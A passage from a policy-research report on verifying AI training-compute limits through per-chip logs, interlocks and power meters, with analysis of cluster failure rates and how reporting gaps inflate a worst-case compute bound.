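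The wait slows evasion but doesn't correct the count. After the first restart, the log shows at most 10²⁶ operations for a model that has used up to twice that. The 30-month figure also applies only if the runs happen one after another. An operator with enough chips could run nine jobs at once, each using 10²⁶ operations to generate training text, wait three months, and then use another 10²⁶ to train a model on all of that text. The model's true total would be 10²⁷ operations after a single wait.

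Petrie and Aarne think that even a few seconds' delay might be enough to slow down clusters that secretly train one model in parallel. This is plausible if the clusters exchange updates at every step, but the delay would do little to slow training methods that exchange updates only occasionally.

The delay also burdens honest developers. They couldn't train on last week's news or user conversations without an audit, and a company that bought a model from a developer without interlocks would have to wait before improving it.

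A different approach is to fix the starting point cryptographically. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, proposes a system in which the developer publishes a fingerprint of the model's design, its dataset and its initial weights before training. A "genesis proof" then checks all three. Together with the seed test described earlier, this could show that a run began from random numbers, so the operator wouldn't have to wait. It wouldn't show how much computing went into the dataset.

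### Chips without an interlock

The worst-case total misses an unlisted chip because the verifier doesn't know to include it. When the count follows data from chip to chip, an unlisted chip can contribute only by sending data into the logged system, where the data counts as coming from outside and needs an audit or a delay. The interlocks could also encrypt their messages so that only approved chips can read them. Petrie and Aarne estimate that the encryption would take the equivalent of about 0.5% of an H100's computing power for traffic to the wider network, and 3% for the faster NVLink connections between neighboring chips.

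The easiest version of the design puts the interlock in the network card, which other companies can replace without Nvidia's help. Petrie and Aarne favor this version, but it would miss traffic on those faster connections, such as the NVLink connections that join 72 chips in Nvidia's NVL72 rack. The verifier could treat the whole rack as one source and count all its chips together. If the rack were sealed, technicians couldn't open it to replace a failed chip, so it would need spare chips inside. Network switches that do arithmetic on passing data would need interlocks as well.

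None of this helps if the operator trains the entire model on chips without interlocks, and Petrie and colleagues expect that determined groups will always be able to find some. They suggest preventing large secret data centers by monitoring chip factories and registering all powerful AI chips in an international database. The verifier would then still need a list of chips, but would not have to show which chips worked on which run.

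### How far development has got

The per-source log is still a design. The existing flexHEG prototype that Petrie and Aarne mention only measures power. They estimate that a program costing $10 million to $100 million could produce a working system, which could be deployed in two to four years if it fits easily into current hardware. The software for basic checks such as counting operations would take about four person-years, while designing a trustworthy processor could take 10 to 40.

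Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues are less optimistic. In June 2026, they wrote that no technical means of verifying claims about training existed, and they estimated that specialised verification chips would take six to ten years to develop. They expect flexHEG to take even longer because countries would have to agree on the design. Nobody appears to have built a working per-source log by late 2026, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues have not built their own system either. They think a deployable proof of concept of it is possible in about three years, but it would not yet cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token.

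Researchers also disagree about whether rival states could ever trust such a device. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* argues that neither side should have to rely on a chip the other might have compromised, and prefers network taps and repeated checks on separate machines. Cankaya, who wrote it, also considers total training compute too coarse to expose covert AI development and wants evidence about each workload. These objections are much weaker for a domestic compute threshold, where the regulator needs the total and both sides may be willing to trust the same manufacturer.

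## How often chips drop out of large runs, and for how long

Every hour missing from a chip's record raises the worst-case total, so the verifier needs to know how many missing hours to expect. Companies that run large clusters publish failure figures, but these mix three events: jobs pausing, servers leaving the run for repair, and reports failing to arrive. Only a missing report can leave a gap in the record, and a later reading from the same session may still fill it.

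### Meta's job on 32,000 GPUs

Meta's *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a recurring training job on about 32,000 GPUs that had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. At the usual eight GPUs per server, that is about nine interruptions a day, or one every 2.6 hours. The job's *effective training time*, the share of time in which it made progress, was still 95% to 97%. If interruptions caused all of the lost time, each one accounted for roughly five to eight minutes.

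Hardware caused 78% of the interruptions. GPU memory faults were the largest group, at 23%, followed by faults in devices on the servers' internal connections, at 18%. Faulty GPU computation, once the leading cause, had fallen to 7%.

Some of these faults keep a server out of the run for much longer than others. A reboot usually cleared operating system crashes, but Meta's engineers needed several hours to several days to trace cases in which a chip silently produced wrong numbers. They traced all 37 interruptions of that kind to seven servers.

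### The projection to 100,000 GPUs

Salpekar and colleagues expect much more frequent failures at 100,000 GPUs, with one every 18 minutes. In ordinary synchronous training, all the chips wait while the job finds a replacement, reconnects everything and reloads the last checkpoint. This takes up to ten minutes at that scale, partly because opening the connections takes about 200 seconds with 98,000 GPUs, compared with 17 seconds with 16,000. A ten-minute recovery leaves eight minutes of training in every 18, or 44%.

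The projection depends heavily on the failure rate. One failure every 18 minutes on 12,500 servers is 6.4 per 1,000 servers per day, nearly three times the rate on the 32,000-GPU job. At that job's rate, failures would come about every 50 minutes, and a ten-minute stall after each one would still leave 80% of the time for training.

Meta's remedy is to divide the chips into 12 groups, each of which trains its own copy of the model on different data and regularly exchanges updates with the others. When a chip fails, only its group stops for the full ten minutes. The other 11 stall for about three minutes and then carry on. Effective training time becomes

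(8 + 7 × 11/12) ÷ 18 ≈ 80%.

(The paper prints 11/18 where the formula needs 11/12, but its answer of 80% is right.)

The three-minute figure comes from a single test on 98,000 GPUs, in which Salpekar and colleagues shut down one group and let it rejoin. Training stalled for about three minutes when the group failed and for another 100 seconds when it rejoined. Counting both stalls would lower the result to about 72%. The researchers later fixed a bug and found a way to avoid another delay, which together should save 90 seconds, but they hadn't yet repeated the test.

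With this method, a verifier would see one broken chip take a whole group of 8,192 GPUs out of the run. The system reboots all of them before the group rejoins. At one failure every 18 minutes, groups would leave and return 80 times a day, even though almost all their chips were healthy.

### Systems that resize a run in seconds

*LiveR* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shortens the pause further, though at much smaller scale. It moves a running job to a different set of chips by preparing the new arrangement in the background. On 32 GPUs, training stopped for two to six seconds, compared with up to about 150 seconds for a restart. The method needs advance warning, such as the two minutes' notice that cloud companies give before they reclaim cheap capacity. After a sudden failure, it falls back on a saved model.

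*ELASWAVE* (Kang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) also handles unplanned failures. On 96 Huawei chips, it repaired the communication links among the remaining chips within a second, but that is only one part of recovery.

When resizing a job is quick, it is practical to change the set of chips far more often. In one 24-hour test, Liu and colleagues resized their job 47 times and lost seven minutes in total. At Meta's rate of 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 server-days, the four servers in that test would have one interruption in about 109 days. On clusters that use such systems, prices and scheduling would therefore cause most arrivals and departures, and equipment failures would cause few.

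### How long servers stay out

Meta's paper doesn't report how long its faulty servers stayed out of the run, but Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) gives some idea of how long such absences last. It covers a cluster of 63 servers in South Korea that trained a language model in late 2025. The cluster had 504 Nvidia B200 GPUs, a newer chip than the H100. The job used 60 servers at a time and left three spare.

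A failure typically stopped the whole job for a few hours. The median was 1.9 hours for the four automatic recoveries and 3.3 hours for the 17 manual ones, and the longest took 53 hours. One automatic recovery took almost ten hours because engineers had replaced some hardware without renewing its software licenses, so the job couldn't assemble 60 working servers.

Individual servers stayed out of the job much longer. Lablup's reported hours and percentages imply that one server was out for about 1,150 hours, or 48 of the 73 days in the study, and another for about 620 hours. These servers still did work while they were out, because operators who suspected a server of slowing the large job often gave it a smaller job of its own, which kept the scheduler from assigning it to the large one. The first server spent 793 of its roughly 1,150 hours on such jobs.

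Microsoft Research's *SIGMA* (2025) has better data on repairs, from a cluster that grew from 1,688 to 2,144 accelerators between March and August 2025. The accelerators were a new type that Microsoft doesn't name. In the early months, the cluster had 5.5 disruptions a day, and a job took 2.5 hours on average to resume. By July, after Microsoft had automated fault detection and recovery, jobs resumed in about ten minutes.

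The time to return a faulty server to service fell from 116 hours to 12, according to the paper's overview. A more detailed table shows a fall from 56 hours to 5, but it assumes that replacement hardware is immediately available, so the longer times are more realistic. In March, detecting the fault took 27 of the 56 hours, so a server could be faulty for more than a day before its operators knew.

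Microsoft also reports the share of accelerators available for work, which needs no assumption about repair times. It rose from 86.3% in March to 97.8% in July, so the unavailable share fell from 13.7% to 2.2%.

### Earlier clusters, and what counts as a failure

The best-known older figure comes from Meta's training of Llama 3 in 2024, which had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on up to 16,384 H100s. That is about one every three hours, or 3.8 per 1,000 servers per day if the run used all the chips throughout. Borrill (2026), in *The Ghost in the Datacenter*, reports that Llama 3 kept its effective training time above 90%, and that a ByteDance run on 9,600 GPUs reached 97% over three months. Borrill argues for his own new network protocol, but these figures come from Meta and ByteDance.

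Early detection avoids much of the time otherwise lost after a failure. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) gives detection times of 10 seconds for a lost GPU, 30 seconds for a crashed network card and a minute for a failed switch. Without ByteDance's inspections, the training software would take about ten minutes to time out after any of these failures.

Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, studied two Meta clusters of A100 GPUs over 11 months. The larger cluster, with 16,000 GPUs, had 6.5 failures per 1,000 server-days, compared with 2.3 for the smaller one, which had 8,000 GPUs. The clusters had the same basic design, and the researchers suspect that heavier workloads wore out more GPUs on the larger one.

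They counted a failure when a job on more than 128 GPUs ended because a server stopped responding, or ended in an error around the time of a serious hardware warning. A different definition can change the rate considerably, even on one cluster. Lablup's records support at least three:

| What counts as a failure | Number | Per 1,000 server-days |
|---|---|---|
| A failure event in the operators' records | 17 | 4.9 |
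| A fault on one server at one time | 21 | 6.1 |
| A training session that ended abnormally | 23 | 7.1 |

The first two rates divide by 63 servers over 55 days, and the third by 60 servers over 1,294 hours of training.

### Server-days out per 1,000

None of these papers converts its interruption rate into time out of service, but the arithmetic is short:

server-days out per 1,000 = removals per 1,000 server-days × days out per removal.

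If each interruption of Meta's 32,000-GPU job removed one server for 12 hours, the job would lose 2.3 × 0.5 ≈ 1.2 server-days per 1,000. Microsoft's times of 116 hours before automation and 12 hours after it give a range for the other clusters. The table also converts effective training time to server-days lost, so 97% becomes 30 per 1,000.

| Cluster | Interruptions | Lost by the whole job | Out for repair, 12 hours each | Out for repair, 116 hours each |
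|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 32,000 GPUs | 2.3 | 30–50 | 1.2 | 11.2 |
| Meta's projection, 100,000 GPUs | 6.4 | 556, or 200 with groups | 3.2 | 31.0 |
| Lablup, 504 GPUs | 4.9 | at least 34 | 2.5 | 23.8 |
| Llama 3, 16,384 GPUs | 3.8 | under 100 | 1.9 | 18.4 |
| ByteDance, 9,600 GPUs | – | 30 | – | – |
| Meta research, 16,000 GPUs | 6.5 | 100–150 | 3.3 | 31.5 |
| Meta research, 8,000 GPUs | 2.3 | 100–150 | 1.2 | 11.3 |

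All figures are per 1,000 server-days. The research clusters' losses cover their largest, highest-priority jobs and include time spent waiting for chips. Lablup's loss is the time when no 60-server session was running.

The repair columns are rough, because they're too high where a reboot fixed the problem and too low where operators kept a suspect server out for weeks. They can be checked against Microsoft's data. If its accelerators also sat eight to a server, 5.5 disruptions a day on about 200 servers is 27.6 per 1,000 server-days. At 116 hours (4.85 days) per disruption, 134 of every 1,000 server-days would be lost, close to the 137 implied by the cluster's availability in March.

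In every row with both figures, the whole job lost more time than single servers lost to repairs. But most chips in a paused job are healthy and powered, so they could keep reporting. Chips were also computing during some of the lost time. Lablup's 23 abnormal endings erased 22.6 hours of progress, which 480 GPUs then had to repeat.

### What the figures say about missing reports

The invented run with 5% of its chip-time in gaps was missing reports for 50 of every 1,000 server-days, more than repairs account for in any row of the table. The 5% figure could still be realistic, because reports can also go missing while every server is working.

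Kokolis and colleagues come closest to measuring how often chips drop out and for how long. Their scheduler checks for regular signals from each server and records a specific type of failure when a server stops responding. Such failures ended 0.1% of jobs on the larger cluster. But most jobs on that cluster used less than one server, and the figure doesn't measure how many hours servers were silent.

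Meta collects communication records from every GPU every 5 to 20 seconds, and Lablup samples its servers every 30 seconds. Neither paper reports what share of these readings failed to arrive, but operators could calculate it from their own logs. Over 55 days, each monitoring program should have delivered about ten million samples across Lablup's 63 servers, so comparing that number with the samples in the database would give a loss rate. That rate would be only a guide to the loss of signed reports, which also depend on the signing hardware and the connection to the verifier.

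A server can keep reporting after one of its GPUs fails. When one of Lablup's GPUs lost its connection to the rest of the machine, the monitoring system still received measurements from the server's main processor. Those measurements showed a sharp drop in activity at the moment of the fault. This supports keeping a chip's running total on a separate part that can still work after the chip fails.

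Conversely, a server that has stopped reporting may still be running programs. Borrill points out that silence alone doesn't show whether a message is delayed or lost, a link is broken, or a machine is dead. Kubernetes, widely used software for managing servers, waits 40 seconds before it marks a server as unreachable and, by default, another 300 before it moves the server's programs elsewhere. If only the network has failed, the programs keep running on the cut-off server in the meantime.

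### Failures that strike many machines together

Failure rates vary over time, and a single cause can produce many failures, which an average rate hides. On the larger of Meta's research clusters, the monthly average ranged from about 2.5 to 17.5 failures per 1,000 server-days. Kokolis and colleagues trace the peaks to particular causes. In late 2023, the main cause was a bug in the GPU driver, which a patch later fixed. In spring 2024, a new health check began taking servers out of service when it found storage missing. That summer, a few servers with bad network links raised the rate on both clusters.

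Faults also recur on the same machines. Kokolis and colleagues identified 24 servers on the larger cluster that repeatedly caused failures. These servers made up 1.2% of the cluster but affected 13% of its daily jobs. At Lablup, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of all exclusions from the main job.

A single fault can also disrupt other jobs through the scheduler. One job on 1,024 GPUs at Meta failed and restarted 35 times. Because it had high priority, it pushed out other jobs 548 times, affecting more than 7,000 GPUs. The records of those chips would show a change of job, although the fault was elsewhere.

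Problems with shared equipment can stop many servers at once. Slow access to shared storage once held up Lablup's entire 60-server job for more than eight hours, a loss of 20 server-days. A failed network switch can cut off every server that depends on it. Borrill cites Alibaba's finding that 0.051% of the switches connecting its servers crash or develop critical errors each month. At that rate, a cluster with 1,000 such switches would have one of these failures about every two months. In newer designs, a single repair can also take more chips offline. Kokolis and colleagues expect engineers to repair Nvidia's GB200 systems by the 72-GPU rack instead of by the server.

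In the invented 50,000-chip run, a network fault blocked reports from a thousand chips for an afternoon. If it lasted four hours, reports from 125 servers were missing for a total of 21 server-days, as much as for 42 repairs of 12 hours each. A fault in the verifier's collection system could create a larger gap. Losing reports from all 6,250 servers for one hour would leave a gap of 260 server-days, while 12-hour repairs at Meta's rate of 2.3 per thousand server-days would add up to about 430 over the full 60 days. Running totals would include the compute done during either outage if the chips stayed on. A site-wide power cut is harder to recover from because it stops the reports and restarts every chip.

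## How far the worst-case total exceeds real use

The worst-case total counts every unrecorded hour at the chip's fastest rate, so it is too high for any honest operator with gaps in its records. The *overstatement factor* is the worst-case total divided by the operations the chips did. For the invented runs on 50,000 and 41,000 chips, it was 1.2. The formulas and worked figures below are original except where the text names a source.

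### The formula

Suppose the chips on the candidate list have T seconds of chip-time between them. A share f of that time, the *uncovered share*, falls in gaps. The chips do uP operations per second in the covered time, so the readings record uP(1 − f)T operations, and the verifier adds γPfT for the gaps. If the chips did nothing during the gaps, the recorded operations are the real total, and the overstatement factor is

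[uP(1 − f)T + γPfT] ÷ [uP(1 − f)T] = 1 + γf / (u(1 − f)).

P and T cancel, so the size of the cluster and the length of the run make no difference.

| Uncovered share f | u = 0.3, γ = 1 | u = 0.4, γ = 1 | u = 0.5, γ = 1 | u = 0.3, γ = 2 | u = 0.4, γ = 2 | u = 0.5, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.003 | 1.003 | 1.002 | 1.007 | 1.005 | 1.004 |
| 1% | 1.034 | 1.025 | 1.020 | 1.067 | 1.051 | 1.040 |
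| 5% | 1.175 | 1.132 | 1.105 | 1.351 | 1.263 | 1.211 |
| 20% | 1.833 | 1.625 | 1.500 | 2.667 | 2.250 | 2.000 |

The bound is at most 7% too high when 1% of the time is uncovered, and 1.5 to 2.7 times the real total when 20% is uncovered. The excess grows faster than the uncovered fraction f because each idle hour in a gap adds to the compute assumed for gaps and also leaves one hour less of recorded work to compare it with.

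Chips may also work through some of a gap. If they average vP operations per second during gaps, the factor becomes

[u(1 − f) + γf] ÷ [u(1 − f) + vf].

When the chips keep working at their usual rate during their reporting gaps, v equals u and the factor is 1 + f(γ/u − 1). For the 50,000-chip run, with f = 0.05, u = 0.4 and γ = 2, this gives the 1.2 above. If the same chips had been idle during their gaps, the factor would have been 1.26. The bound therefore exceeds real use by the most when the missing chips were broken, which is the most innocent explanation for a gap.

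Utilisation and format matter only through the ratio γ/u, which is the number of hours of ordinary work that one missing hour adds to the bound. For a 16-bit run on H100s at 40% utilisation, it is 2 ÷ 0.4 = 5 hours. The ratio is the chip's fastest possible rate divided by its actual rate, so it doesn't depend on which format's peak rate the operator uses to calculate utilisation. Pedersen and colleagues describe a run on 6,144 GB200s whose engineers sometimes switched from a mixture of 16-, 8- and 4-bit numbers to 16-bit alone while debugging. The chips did about as many operations per second as before, but reported utilisation rose because the 16-bit peak is lower. The format ratio γ would rise in proportion, so a missing hour would add about the same amount to the bound in both modes.

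The formula also covers chips that never worked on the run. In the earlier purchase-records example, 41,000 chips reported and nobody could account for another 5,000. Those 5,000 made up 10.9% of the combined chip-time, and with γ = 2 they raise the bound to 1.61 times the real total, even if every report from the other 41,000 arrives.

### Four cases on one cluster

Meta's job on about 32,000 GPUs provides a realistic failure rate. With 4,000 eight-GPU servers and 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, there are 9.2 interruptions a day. We assume that utilisation is 40%, γ is 1 and the chips do nothing during gaps.

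In the mildest case, each interruption leaves one server missing from the record for one day. On average, 9.2 of the 4,000 servers are then missing at any time, so f is 0.23%. If the server is missing for seven days instead, f is 1.6%.

In the third case, each interruption stops reports from the whole job for ten minutes, which adds up to 92 minutes a day, or 6.4% of the time. The fourth case uses Meta's projection for 100,000 GPUs, in which the job stops for ten of every 18 minutes, and assumes that no chip reports while the job is stopped.

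| Unrecorded time | Uncovered share f | Overstatement factor |
|---|---|---|
| One server for one day per interruption | 0.23% | 1.006 |
| One server for seven days per interruption | 1.6% | 1.041 |
| The whole job for ten minutes per interruption | 6.4% | 1.171 |
| The whole job for ten of every 18 minutes | 55.6% | 4.125 |

One day is a reasonable middle value for repair time. *SIGMA* reports best-case averages of about 56 hours before Microsoft automated the process and 5 hours after, assuming replacement hardware is at hand. Those times would make the excess 1.3% and 0.1%, respectively.

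The last two cases arise only when the reporting software stops with the job.

The third case is worse if every interruption also restarts every chip and resets its counter. With hourly reports, the chips would have done half an hour of unreported work on average before each interruption. Adding the ten-minute pause makes the gap 40 minutes and raises the bound to 1.48 times the real total.

### Why the number of silent machines matters most

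The fourth case has more frequent failures than the third. On 4,000 servers, one failure every 18 minutes is 80 a day, nearly nine times the rate in the other cases. Combining both failure rates with both kinds of gap shows how much each contributes to the excess:

| Each failure leaves unrecorded | 9.2 failures a day | 80 failures a day |
|---|---|---|
| One server for one day | 0.6% | 5.1% |
| The whole job for ten minutes | 17% | 312% |

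The higher failure rate multiplies the excess by 9 in the first row and by 18 in the second. Losing reports from the whole job instead of one server multiplies it by 30 in the first column and by 61 in the second. The whole-job gap is 144 times shorter, but ten minutes without reports from 4,000 servers adds up to 28 server-days.

The bound can stay close to real use even when servers fail often, provided repairs are short. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025), a study of failures in H100s and A100s, reports an average of 67 hours between failures per server. That is 358 failures per 1,000 server-days, more than 150 times Meta's rate. But the average failure took only 0.3 hours to service, so each server was available 99.5% of the time. If those 0.3 hours were the only gaps, the bound would be 1.1% too high at 40% utilisation.

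On newer hardware, a single fault is more likely to stop many chips from reporting. If a whole 72-GPU rack, equivalent to nine of these servers, stopped reporting for a day, the excess in the mildest case would rise from 0.6% to 5.3%.

Software can also reduce the overestimate. With the 100,000-GPU job split into the 12 groups that Salpekar and colleagues tested, the bound would be about 14% too high if only the failed group stopped reporting, or 62% if the other groups also stopped reporting during their three-minute stalls. The bound is 312% too high when the whole job stops training and reporting.

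The gap also depends on the kind of training. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a reinforcement-learning run on about 10,500 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. About 80% of the job's resources were servers that ran the model to produce practice attempts, and a smaller group updated the model. Software could usually replace a failed server in the first group without stopping training. Only about 16% of failures hit the smaller group, and those required restarting the whole job.

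### How much of a limit an honest operator loses

To prove compliance with a limit, the operator must keep the worst-case total below it. Its real total can therefore be at most the limit divided by the overstatement factor. With a limit of 10²⁶ and the overstatement from the mildest case, the operator can use at most 0.994 × 10²⁶, which is 0.6% below the limit.

The loss is greater on newer chips. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026), an Allen Institute for AI report on training software, lists the peak rates of recent Nvidia chips. The B300 can do 2,250 trillion operations per second in 16-bit, 4,500 trillion in 8-bit and 13,500 trillion in 4-bit. If the law counts operations in every format, γ for a 16-bit run is therefore 6 on a B300, compared with 4 on a B200, which has a lower 4-bit peak, and 2 on an H100.

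| Unrecorded time | Limit lost, γ = 1 | Limit lost, γ = 2 | Limit lost, γ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One server for one day per interruption | 0.6% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| One server for seven days per interruption | 3.9% | 7.6% | 19.7% |
| The whole job for ten minutes per interruption | 14.6% | 25.4% | 50.6% |
| The whole job for ten of every 18 minutes | 75.8% | 86.2% | 94.9% |

A run on 32,000 H100s at 40% utilisation needs about 90 days of uninterrupted training to reach 10²⁶ operations. With γ = 1, the operator would have to give up half a day of that training in the first case, nearly four days in the second, 13 in the third and 69 in the last.

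These losses matter only to an operator whose run would otherwise come close to the cap. A 60-day run on this cluster does at most 0.66 × 10²⁶ operations at 40% utilisation, so it passes easily with γ = 1 in the first three cases. In the fourth case, the chips do only 0.29 × 10²⁶ operations, but the worst-case total is 1.22 × 10²⁶, so the operator can't prove compliance even though it has used less than a third of its allowance.

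### How much the excess varies between runs

An operator planning a run needs to know how much the excess might differ from its average. This variation doesn't affect the bound, because the verifier calculates the bound from the gaps that actually occurred.

The simplest model treats failures as independent events that arrive at random at a constant average rate, which statisticians call a Poisson process. Over 60 days, the 4,000 servers would have 552 failures on average. If each server is missing for one day on average, the expected loss is 552 server-days out of 240,000. The standard deviation of the loss is

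√(expected failures × average squared length of an outage).

Suppose outage lengths follow an exponential distribution, in which most outages are short and a few are much longer. The average squared length is twice the square of the mean, so the standard deviation of the total loss is √(552 × 2) ≈ 33 server-days. About 95% of runs would lose between 486 and 618 server-days. With γ = 1, the excess would be between 0.51% and 0.65%, a range narrow enough for an operator to plan around.

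Real outages are less regular, and the standard deviation can grow considerably while the average stays the same:

| Outages | Expected server-days lost | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, always one day | 552 | 23 |
| Independent, exponential lengths | 552 | 33 |
| One in a hundred lasts 30 days, the rest are shorter | 552 | 74 |
| Servers fail nine at a time and return together | 552 | 100 |

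The third row resembles the cluster that Lablup studied, where one server stayed out of the main job for 48 days. The fourth row represents a data center that repairs 72-GPU racks as single units. Even there, the excess would be below about 0.8% in 95% of runs.

The estimate is far too low for a site-wide outage. If the verifier loses one day of reports from all 4,000 servers and cannot recover them, that adds 4,000 server-days and brings the total to 4,552. This is 120 standard deviations above the independent model's average, and the excess rises from 0.6% to 4.8%. An outage of 3 hours and 19 minutes would add as much to the bound as all the expected repairs in 60 days.

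Adding such outages to the model doesn't give a useful average either. Suppose the whole site goes unrecorded for four hours, once every 120 days on average. The expected loss over 60 days rises to 885 server-days, with a standard deviation of 473. But almost no run would lose close to 885. About 61% of runs would have no such outage and lose about 552 server-days, while most of the others would have one outage and lose about 1,219. An operator should therefore estimate its ordinary repairs and decide separately how many site-wide outages to allow for.

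Reflection AI reports several power events that made its entire fleet unusable, though it doesn't say how long they lasted. It also reports problems with shared storage, two of which began with network changes.

### Utilisation in published training runs

The four cases assume 40% utilisation, which is higher than most recent figures for large runs. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering dangerous material out of training data, measured one of the highest recent figures on a small cluster of 128 H100s. Each chip performed 558 trillion operations per second, or 56% of its peak.

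The 608 production jobs that Pedersen and colleagues examined averaged only 25% utilisation, and the largest, on 5,888 H100s, had a reported utilisation of about 14%. A separate review of several large Nvidia clusters found that training utilisation averaged about 20% over two weeks. Nvidia's engineers consider 35% to 50% healthy.

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates costs at two Chinese AI companies by assuming utilisation of 15% to 35% for pretraining on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections, and 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning. Its appendix gives a lower range for reinforcement learning, 1% to 10%. These ranges are assumed rather than measured, but they are consistent with Nvidia's data in suggesting that 40% is optimistic.

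Tao and colleagues reached 31% to 40% of the 16-bit peak on 16 to 512 B300s. In their models, each token passes through only some of the model's parts. They chose those parts at random for the benchmarks, which spreads the work evenly. Real training may spread it less evenly and therefore run slower.

Reflection AI pretrained its Beam model on 6,144 GB300s at 21% utilization once the run had settled, and 18% averaged over all executed steps. The difference came from restarts. After each one, the run took a median of 34 minutes to return to 90% of its normal speed, and 19 times it crashed again before fully recovering. Chips that keep reporting during this slow period leave no gap, but they do less work, so the compute that the worst-case total assumes for other gaps becomes larger relative to the real total.

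| Source | Chips | Utilisation | Hours of work added by one missing hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Deep Ignorance* | 128 H100s | 56% | 3.5 |
| Denain and Wu, pretraining (assumed) | H800s | 15–35% | 6–13 |
| Denain and Wu, reinforcement learning (assumed) | H800s | 5–20% | 10–40 |
| Pedersen and colleagues, average job | 8–5,888 H100s | 25% | 8 |
| Pedersen and colleagues, largest jobs | 5,888 H100s | 14% | 15 |
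| Tao and colleagues | 16–512 B300s | 31–40% | 15–20 |
| Reflection AI, pretraining | 6,144 GB300s | 18% | 33 |

The last column is γ/u, with γ = 2 for the H100 and H800 and γ = 6 for the B300 and GB300. This assumes that the GB300 has the same format ratio as the B300, and the H800 the same ratio as the H100.

Most of these figures are for model utilisation. Hardware utilisation can be higher, which would lower the values in the last column. For example, Tao and colleagues trained a 1.2-trillion-parameter model at 38% model utilisation while recomputing intermediate results in every layer. If that meant repeating the entire forward pass, hardware utilisation was about 51%, and a missing hour would add 12 hours of work instead of 16. Reflection AI recomputed nothing during pretraining, so its figure for that stage needs no correction.

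Reflection AI also reports 7.7% for a later stage of training on very long texts. That figure leaves out the operations that compare tokens with one another. Those operations were about 2% of the total in pretraining, but their share grows as texts get longer, so the chips' actual use was probably higher than 7.7%.

The four cases were based on 40% utilisation and γ = 1, which give a γ/u of 2.5 hours. Reflection AI's figure of 33 hours would multiply the excess in each case by about 13. One server missing for a day per interruption would then add 7.7% to the bound instead of 0.6%, and ten minutes without reports from the whole job would make the bound more than three times the real total.

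The rise from 2.5 to 33 combines a factor of 2.2 from lower utilisation and a factor of 6 from the format ratio. Future chips may raise the format ratio if manufacturers keep improving low-precision arithmetic faster than 16-bit arithmetic. An efficient operator can offset only part of the rise, since even at 56% utilisation on a B300, each missing hour would count as almost 11 hours of work.

### The Beam pretraining run

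Reflection AI publishes enough detail to estimate a worst-case total for a real run. Beam's pretraining lasted 21.9 days, and 77% of that time went to steps that the run kept. The 6,144 chips ran at 18% of their 16-bit peak of 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations per second each, so they did about 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations in those steps. Beam uses 23.4 billion parameters for each token and trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, so the rule of thumb, 6 × parameters × tokens, gives a similar total of 3.3 × 10²⁴.

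The run had 103 recoveries, and the median time from a failure to the next completed training step was 9.7 minutes. If every recovery took that long and stopped all the chips from reporting, about 16.7 hours would be missing from the record. Reflection AI also used the cluster for other purposes for 1.7 days during the run. If the chips didn't report then either, and the company couldn't prove what the chips were doing, the verifier would have to count those days as well.

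| Unrecorded time | Gaps charged at 16-bit rate | Gaps charged at 8-bit rate | Gaps charged at 4-bit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 103 recoveries | 4.5 | 5.3 | 8.6 |
| 103 recoveries and 1.7 days of other use | 6.5 | 9.3 | 20.8 |

All totals are in units of 10²⁴ operations and leave out steps that the run later discarded.

The European threshold is 10 in these units. Pretraining alone used about a third of that, but with the 4-bit charge the worst-case total is more than twice the threshold. Most of the excess comes from the 1.7 days of other use, which add about two and a half times as much as all 103 recoveries combined. Reflection AI's later fixes raised the share of time spent on steps it kept to 92% in the last fifth of the run, but fewer crashes would not reduce those 1.7 days.

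## Narrowing the gaps with other evidence

In the estimate for Reflection AI's Beam run, 1.7 days of other use added more to the worst-case total than 103 crashes did. Outside evidence can reduce the compute counted for such a gap, and the total remains an upper bound as long as the evidence limits what the chips *could* have done. The gap calculations below are original except where the text names a source.

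### Proof that a chip was off

Proof that a chip had no power for some period removes all the operations that period added to the upper bound. This matters most for chips that fail permanently. The chip that died on day 10 of the 60-day run added 8.6 × 10²¹ operations for the 50 days it didn't report. If the operator can prove that technicians removed it a day later, that falls to 1.7 × 10²⁰, or 2% as much.

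A repair ticket gives the date of removal, but the operator writes it, so an electricity meter is better evidence. Baker and colleagues suggest fitting a meter to the unit that supplies power to each server and protecting it with tamper-evident packaging and cameras. Inspectors would also look for hidden power cables. They could read the meters' logs on site under the operator's supervision, as inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) do with their own devices.

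A server's power meter can show that all eight of its chips were off. But if one chip has failed and the other seven are running, changes in their power use can hide whether the eighth is drawing any. Baker and colleagues note that metering each chip precisely may require a redesigned server, with a device between every chip and its power supply. Meters added to existing sites are more likely to measure a whole rack or building, according to *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026). An operator may therefore have to switch off seven healthy chips to prove that the eighth was off.

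A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would require hardware to be switched off whenever other methods can't give enough assurance, with continual checks that it stays off. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, consider a complete shutdown a reliable last resort for declared facilities, because an operator can cut the power to every chip from one point.

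A milder rule could work for reporting gaps, such as requiring a server that can't report to shut down after an hour. If the hypothetical network fault that silenced 1,000 H100s lasted four hours, this rule would avoid a charge of 2.2 × 10²² operations against the cap, and the operator would lose 0.4 × 10²² operations of training. An operator close to the cap would accept that trade, but one with plenty of room would rather keep training.

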